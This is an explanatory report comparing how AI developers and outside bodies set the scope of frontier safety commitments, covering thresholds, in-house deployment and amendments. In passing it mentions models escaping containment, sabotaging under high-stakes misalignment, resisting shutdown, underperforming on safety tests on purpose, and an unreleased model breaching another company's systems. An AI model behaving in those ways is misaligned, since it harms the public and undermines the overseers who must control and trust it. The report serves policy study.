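# Who decides what AI safety commitments cover: developers or outside bodies

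## What does the scope of a safety commitment decide?

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks and models that act on their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the science.

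The scope of a safety framework determines which developers, models, risks and decisions it covers, and what triggers its duties. A company can keep every promise in its framework and still build or use a dangerous model if the model, the danger or the use falls outside that scope. In most frameworks, the developer sets the scope. Since 2025, laws and official codes in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have begun to set parts of it. There is disagreement over whether developers or outside bodies should set the scope.

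### From a test result to a duty

Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison use capability thresholds, which describe what a model might become able to do that would mean its developer must have stronger safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains that an if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place and will hold the model back until they are.

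Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons. His hypothetical user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no specialist experience. The commitment applies if the model would give this person a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging CBRN weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor store it.

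Nobody can test for that capability directly, because doing so would mean making the weapon. Developers mostly run easier tests, such as questions on chemistry and biology, and reason that a model that fails the easy task cannot do the hard one. They also need a safety margin, because models improve between tests. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to testing a model each time its effective compute (roughly the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level, so a model just below the warning level at one test would be at most about two thirds of the way to the dangerous level at the next. If a test gave warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and determine whether the warning was correct.

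The arithmetic depends on first deciding which risks matter and how much of each to tolerate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for linking capabilities to them. The 10 percent in Karnofsky's example is also an illustration rather than a finding, so someone has to choose the actual figure.

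### What a scope has to settle

Before anyone can say whether a given act falls under a commitment, six matters need an answer.

- Which developers does it bind? California's Senate Bill 53 requires a published framework from a "large frontier developer", and so from no smaller one.
- Which models does it cover? The voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied, where they mentioned particular models, only to those more powerful than anything then on release.
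- Which risks count? In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation.
- Which model decisions does it reach, out of the decisions to train, test, use in-house, release, modify or withdraw a model? OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse of a "High" capability before deployment, but for a "Critical" one it requires them during development too, whatever its plans for the model.
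- What triggers a duty? Under Anthropic's first policy the calendar could do so, because the company promised fresh tests every three months as well as after each fourfold growth in compute.
- Whose judgement settles a doubtful case? OpenAI's original framework used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for help with CBRN weapons, and observers could reasonably differ over its meaning, as Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, points out.

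A model decision is safety-relevant if it triggers a duty under some framework or law. Whether it does depends on the scope of that framework or law, so a dangerous decision may not count as safety-relevant under the commitment in force.

The choice of trigger also affects who can act as judge. Some rules use the amount of computation spent on training as their trigger. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), some experts favoured such triggers because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them. Others objected that developers can game them and that they soon go out of date, and the experts widely agreed that computation alone is too imperfect a proxy to show that a system's risk is unacceptable. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger, but judging whether a model has crossed it takes expertise, access to the model and a good deal of interpretation.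 The better trigger therefore tends to leave more to the judge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses companies' safety practices, found that even the fuller frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes did not make clear who had the authority to decide.

### Writing, applying and amending

Control over scope consists of the powers to write what a commitment covers, to judge whether a case falls under it, and to change what it covers. Different people or bodies can hold these powers, but discussions of "self-regulation" tend to treat them as one.

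Anthropic made nearly all the decisions about its first safety policy itself. It drafted the text, with advice from ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. It also ran the tests, and if a test indicated danger, the company would determine whether the test had been "overly conservative". Changes needed the approval of its board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in its governance. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* accurately describes the protocols as ones the company was "unilaterally adopting".

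Developers and outside bodies can also divide these decisions in other ways. The California legislature set part of the scope by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but it left them to define their own thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. Karnofsky describes an arrangement in which a developer sets its own standard for safe deployment and an outside team, such as the British government's AI Safety Institute, does part of the judging. The team attacks the safeguards and certifies them only if it fails to break through.

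The power to amend a commitment is easy to overlook because it is rarely used, but it can undo the effects of the other two powers. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed persuasion among the risks that OpenAI's framework covered. By the December edition, OpenAI had a second version of the framework, and persuasion was no longer on the list. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in 2026, the ninth version in METR's *Published company policies*. Some revision is unavoidable in a young field, and a commitment that nobody could revise would soon be useless. But even an outside judge who applies the scope faithfully can apply only the version in force.

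### One decision under two scopes

A few words in a safety commitment can make a large difference, as an invented case shows. A company has one model on the market, which it tested thoroughly before release. Months later, its engineers train the model further on records of their own work, and it becomes much better at planning and running machine-learning experiments. The company does not sell the improved version but gives it to its research staff, who use it to build the next model. Such use within a company is usually called internal deployment.

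Suppose the company commits in its framework to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before its first public release. The improved version is arguably not a new model, and it has no public release, so staff can use it for a year without testing it and the company will still have kept its commitment.

Now suppose the framework reads: *we will test any model, released or not, whenever its capabilities have grown materially since its last test, and before staff use it.* The company must then test the improved version before any researcher uses it, and apply safeguards if the result crosses a threshold. The model, the staff and the risk haven't changed, but the decision to use the model in-house is now safety-relevant under the framework.

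How well the second wording works depends on who decides whether an improvement was material. A research director in a hurry may conclude that it was not, while an outside evaluator with access to the same results may conclude that it was. And if nobody else has a say in amendments, a company that finds the clause a nuisance can delete the words "released or not" for the following quarter.

Anthropic's 2023 policy treated powerful models as a risk even when unreleased, although a defender of the first wording might argue that such models can do little harm to the public. The policy identified "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing a powerful model, because a thief might take the weights or the model might escape on its own during internal use. For models at the next level of danger, the company therefore promised to log and monitor internal use as well, and to keep the records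 for at least 30 days.

### From the White House to Seoul

In the White House commitments of July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". Their promise to publish reports also applied to public releases. The commitments therefore required neither for a model used only inside the company, though the companies did promise to protect the weights of unreleased models in scope.

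The July scope clause covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, which it listed as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that month that the commitments therefore did not apply to any system less capable than GPT-4 or only as capable. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), dated September, contained almost the same duties but applied them to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. This was a large change for companies that trailed the leaders. Under the July clause, such a company could have released one better model after another, up to the level of GPT-4, without having to test any of them, but the September clause covered every advance on its own best model. However, the September clause compared new models with the best one the company had *produced*, whereas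 the July clause had compared them with released models, so a company with a very strong in-house model could release a somewhat weaker one that fell outside the scope.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month and credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. The policy went well beyond the White House text in tying specific safeguards to specific capabilities, and it covered training and internal use. But it covered a narrower range of risks. The White House commitments had included bias and discrimination among the subjects for red-teaming, while Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. The company wrote that harm from broader social processes in which AI plays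 an indirect part was important but "outside the scope of this document".

Publishing a safety framework went from one company's practice to an industry commitment in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, agreed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Each would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, assess whether its models had crossed them, and in the extreme not develop or deploy a model at all. Four more companies joined later. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published frameworks, named six signatories that had yet to produce one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

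The Seoul text required companies to explain how they had arrived at their thresholds, to give examples of intolerable situations, and to set thresholds that made it possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. It left almost everything else about the scope to the signatories. It did not list the severe risks or give a figure for an intolerable one. Companies were to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risk, "if at all". They could change their approach later if they gave their reasons in public. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. The company in the invented case could have signed at Seoul without learning whether in-house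 use counted as deployment. The signatories promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment, but the text defined neither expression, so each company had to settle that question in its own framework.

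## How do developers draw the scope of their own commitments?

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide whether in-house use counts, and Anthropic and OpenAI have decided differently. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 2026, deals with in-house models mainly through periodic risk reports. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 2025, relies on tests before deployment. Both companies describe the models and risks they cover in some detail, but they decide doubtful cases themselves.

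### Released and in-house models

Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the risks of its models together. The report must cover every model on public release at a "coverage date", which falls at most 30 days before publication. For an in-house model to be covered, Anthropic must also "have determined" by publication that the model could pose risks from automated research or high-stakes misalignment that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. High-stakes misalignment means, roughly, that a model with wide access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report must also include any in-house model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", whatever the company thinks of the risks.

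The test for in-house models does not mention weapons, so a model that gave much better help with pathogens, but was no better at research or at acting on its own, could stay out of the reports until its release. Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days if an in-house model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The 30 days run from when the company reaches that conclusion, not from when staff start using the model, so the timing also depends on its judgement. For in-house deployments between two reports, it promises to explain afterwards how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. In practice, the company also has a review process before in-house deployment, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that process.

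OpenAI's framework covers a new deployment, or an update to an existing one, if the model might plausibly cross a capability threshold and no earlier safeguards report already deals with the resulting risks. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent, even one used only in-house, that is significant and substantially advances the capability frontier. A change in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights, may also count, as may a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, it will choose a point during development to apply the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes "the final determination" in ambiguous cases.

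Neither wording clearly covers the hypothetical company's improved model, which only its research staff used, so a research director in a hurry could argue for leaving it out of either framework. OpenAI's wording would cover the model if it were a significant agent and a substantial advance. Anthropic's would cover it if the staff let it run large-scale research by itself, and otherwise only if the company judged its risks significantly greater than before.

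OpenAI has since defined the scope of further safeguards outside its framework. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes new monitoring for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for success. The company now monitors all such training, and all evaluations, that involve tools and a model "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is one of its models). For Astra, a more capable model, it monitors all use with tools. These rules apply well before deployment, the stage at which most of the framework's duties begin. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring the safeguards together across training and deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging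 Face* (2026) called this a rewrite.

### Risks inside and outside the frameworks

The two companies also differ on how bad a harm must be before their commitments cover it. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic had similar figures in its first policy, but now uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Readers can compare an estimate of deaths or damage with OpenAI's figures, but they have to interpret Anthropic's wording. Anthropic addresses legal definitions of the term in a separate compliance document.

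Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. One concerns models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons, and another concerns models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. The other two cover automated research and misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do when a threshold is crossed from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that even users backed by leading states could not do significantly more catastrophic harm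 with the model. Its own plans for that threshold are more limited. It would log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. For as long as it believes it has a significant lead, it must then show that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

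OpenAI has three "Tracked Categories", which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A capability belongs among them if its risk passes five tests:

- *Plausible:* there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* a plausible account of the threat ends in harm on the scale of OpenAI's definition.
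- *Net new:* nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with those actors, using tools from 2021 and no frontier AI.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* the harm follows at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

The requirement that a risk be measurable probably narrows the list the most. A risk can be plausible and enormous and still be left off because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI puts such capabilities in "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds for them. These include a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in safety tests, and to undermine safeguards. They also include nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The requirement is reasonable, since a threshold that nobody could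 measure would let whoever applied it decide anything. But it makes the scope depend on the state of testing as well as on the size of the danger.

OpenAI also concluded that persuasion did not meet its five criteria, and it handles that risk through its rules on model behaviour and product use. It says Meta's framework partly informed the criteria, although Meta's own list of risks did not include AI self-improvement, according to METR's 2025 comparison.

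Developers can leave a category of risk out of their commitments, as a comparison of cybersecurity thresholds shows. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI had two thresholds for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind had one. Anthropic had none, because an earlier version of its policy had put off the decision and version 3.0 dropped the subject. Version 3.4 has no such threshold either.

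In April 2026, two new models took the same test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High in cybersecurity, introduced safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anterola and colleagues point out that this activated no protocol under Anthropic's policy. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with much confidence. The case shows only that Anthropic's policy did not require precautions against hacking, and Anthropic may have taken some anyway.

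A test result alone cannot show whether a model has reached Google DeepMind's cyber or CBRN threshold. Version 3.0 of the company's framework, from September 2025, sets the cyber threshold at enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and it uses the same phrase for CBRN weapons. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while these depend on how much more harm would result, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Expected harm is closer to what matters to the public, but to assess it, someone also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

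### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

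A model's capability level determines which decisions about it trigger a duty. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it externally deploys a model with High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. High cyber capability also calls for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment. For High self-improvement capability, the only specific guideline is to secure the model. This is also the category where in-house use matters most, since OpenAI describes the High level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At the Critical level in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

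OpenAI determines a model's level in stages. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and may ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. The decision also reflects "holistic judgment", so scores alone do not determine it. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it.

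Two companies' thresholds for automated research differ widely. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it sees AI capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. If better methods and more computation normally produced a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic does not count the threshold as met if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, even if AI's contribution is dramatic.

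OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If automation tripled a company's pace of research, measured from the same baseline, the company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold but still short of OpenAI's Critical level.

### Who applies the wording

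At Anthropic, the company's own experts draft each risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the report is adequate and decide on the development and deployment plans that follow from it. The officer also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application." The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after its approval. They must approve it themselves only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little marginal risk beyond what other companies' models already pose.

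OpenAI has a similar process. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent protections. It must judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

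Outsiders have a larger role at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but a limited one. If OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with independent evaluators, but only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted. The company can avoid a compulsory review by publishing nearly everything, which might serve outsiders just as well.

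The Trust can also demand a review of all or part of a report, whatever the report covers, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there. They see everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold, and they may publish their criticisms but not confidential information. But they receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, and they cannot block a deployment. The Trust cannot veto a change to the scope either, because the board approves amendments after consulting it.

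A recent decision by Anthropic exposed a gap in the rule on compulsory review. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic stated in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said in the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The rule applies to a *model* that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the company's next redacted report must go to an outside reviewer if no single model has crossed it. Anthropic itself would resolve this ambiguity, although the outcome may make little difference in practice, since the company separately plans external review at this threshold and METR had already reviewed the section on AI research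 in the August report.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which discusses the February 2026 version, welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". In April, Anthropic gave the Trust its powers over external review, which answers part of the criticism, but the company still writes the reports that the reviewers examine.

### Comparisons across companies

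In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI tested whether such discretion is common. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores do not simply reflect what is possible at present.

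Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. They named categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, but had no process for finding dangers outside those categories. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Companies often qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere mentioned a related role, and the median score on that point was zero.

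Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments were present in the documents, so the percentages don't measure how good those commitments were or what companies did. They also acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. A young field will naturally compare poorly with aviation, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But the gap between the median (20 percent) and the best existing practice (75 percent) was widest in governance. Companies can state who decides without any new science of testing, and other industries have long done so.

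METR's counts look more favourable. According to the summary by Anterola and colleagues, nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 comparison had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, nine specified how often to test and all twelve had some accountability mechanism. The two sets of results are compatible because METR counted only whether an element appeared, and a framework can contain an accountability mechanism that leaves every important decision to the same few executives.

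Anterola and colleagues then asked whether the companies could share minimum thresholds. For harm from people misusing a model, the researchers calculate the expected yearly total as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempted attacks, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between the totals with and without it. They multiply this difference by a factor for access, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, less for restricted access and possibly more if the weights are public.

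The researchers estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion of additional cyber harm a year. Restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level to bring this below $1 billion. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and treat the figures as illustrative, but the estimated harm from public access exceeded $1 billion across their whole range of estimates for current cybercrime. The estimated harm from in-house use alone stayed well below that. This comparison supports focusing commitments on release, but only for misuse by people, because it leaves out harm from a model acting on its own inside the company.

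The proposed minimum for cyberattacks, which does not depend on these dollar figures, would require a developer to strengthen safeguards once a model's success rate on the 32-step attack was statistically distinguishable from zero. All developers would use the same testing set-up and number of attempts, and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Fixing the number of attempts matters because two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Models also succeeded more often with more tokens, so without a fixed budget a company could stay below the threshold by testing with fewer. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold in April 2026.

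Agreement is harder to reach on other risks. The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons describe similar help for relative novices, but Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to quantify that help. For automated research, they proposed a shared threshold based on the observed rate of AI progress, which they consider compatible with all three companies' wording.

The main scope clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI compare as follows.

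| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All released models; in-house models that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks, and any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research | New or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, including significant in-house agents |
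| Risks covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Decisions covered | Release and in-house deployment, through risk reports; delays to development in two situations that depend on competitors | External deployment at High; large-scale in-house deployment at High for cybersecurity; further development at Critical |
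| Who applies the scope | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model and recommends safeguards; leadership makes the final deployment decision |

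## What happens when developers interpret and amend their own scope?

Developers decide unclear cases under their own frameworks, and they often reword the frameworks as a result. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised that its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer would use their judgement to resolve unintended ambiguities, and that it would try to clarify the text in the next version.

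In an early example from October 2024, Anthropic relaxed two rules in its policy that it had just failed to meet. Reviewing its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and, in one domain, had not designed its tests to establish the promised safety margin. The version published that month extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders know of the lapses because the company disclosed them.

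### Narrower standards in spring 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required strong protection against the theft of model weights by most attackers, including criminals, terrorists and the company's own employees. Until then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The amendment excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

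An employee counts as "sophisticated", whatever their skill, if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Critics objected that outsiders did not know how many employees this covered, and that Anthropic had not explained which systems it meant. They also objected to the timing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, eight days after the change, so it seemed to have weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

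Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision" and explained it in the policy's changelog. It argued that the danger from weapons advice at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, more likely to give them that access than theft, which few employees could carry out. For automated research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

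This is a serious argument, although a single thief could give the weights to many people at once by posting them online. It also doesn't explain why the change came that month. A company that finds its standard too broad can make the same argument well before a launch depends on the change.

A second dispute that month concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define each safety level by the time its models reached the one below. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely charged that the company had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without keeping that promise. The policy then in force described the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, but Anthropic wrote only that it planned to add more information about the safeguards later. It had dropped the promise in March, arguing that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped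 in discrete levels". Obsolete later added that the company's version history did not highlight this change, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page covered it.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in the second version of its framework, so a persuasion test result can no longer stop a release. Under the first version, the company could deploy a model only if the risk in each of four tracked categories, including persuasion, was medium or lower after safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI had rated GPT-4o, then its main model, as borderline medium for persuasion. The company now relies on other tools to address this risk, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

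OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies had access to much the same research, so the difference probably reflects how each defines a severe risk.

### Releases without a safety document

Two disputes in the same spring were about what a word in an existing commitment meant. Google and OpenAI had both promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models within scope, and both had signed the Seoul commitments.

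Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to non-paying users within days, but published no model card, its equivalent of a system card. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. A short model card appeared on 16 April. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asking it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks.

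OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and told TechCrunch that the model would not get a system card because it was "not a frontier model". In May, the company said that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than its stronger model o3. It also began to publish safety test results on a web page, including some for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was better than the GPT-4 of 2023, so the White House commitments covered it if the industry frontier stayed where it was in 2023, but not if the frontier moved with each new release.

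OpenAI's reading is defensible, since a weaker model rarely adds much danger. Google's is harder to defend, because the label "experimental" describes the company's plans for a model and does not affect who can use it or what they can do with it. Each company argued that its promise did not yet apply, or did not apply at all, and neither claimed that the omitted document would have been useless. No outside body had the authority to decide whether the promises applied.

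### The rewrite of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved several more demanding ones into its recommendations for the whole industry. These included security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, which Anthropic had earlier expected to require of itself at higher thresholds.

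Anthropic's main justification was a collective-action problem in which a company that paused alone would let less careful companies take the lead. The company that paused would also lose its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic also argued from experience. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. The federal government had also moved slowly. Some later safeguards might be more than any single company could achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had described the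 highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe a further argument about incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Anthropic dealt with this conflict of interest by reducing the consequences of the finding. It could also have given the decision to someone with less to lose.

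Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to a more favourable view partly because the commitment had always been conditional. In 2023, Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

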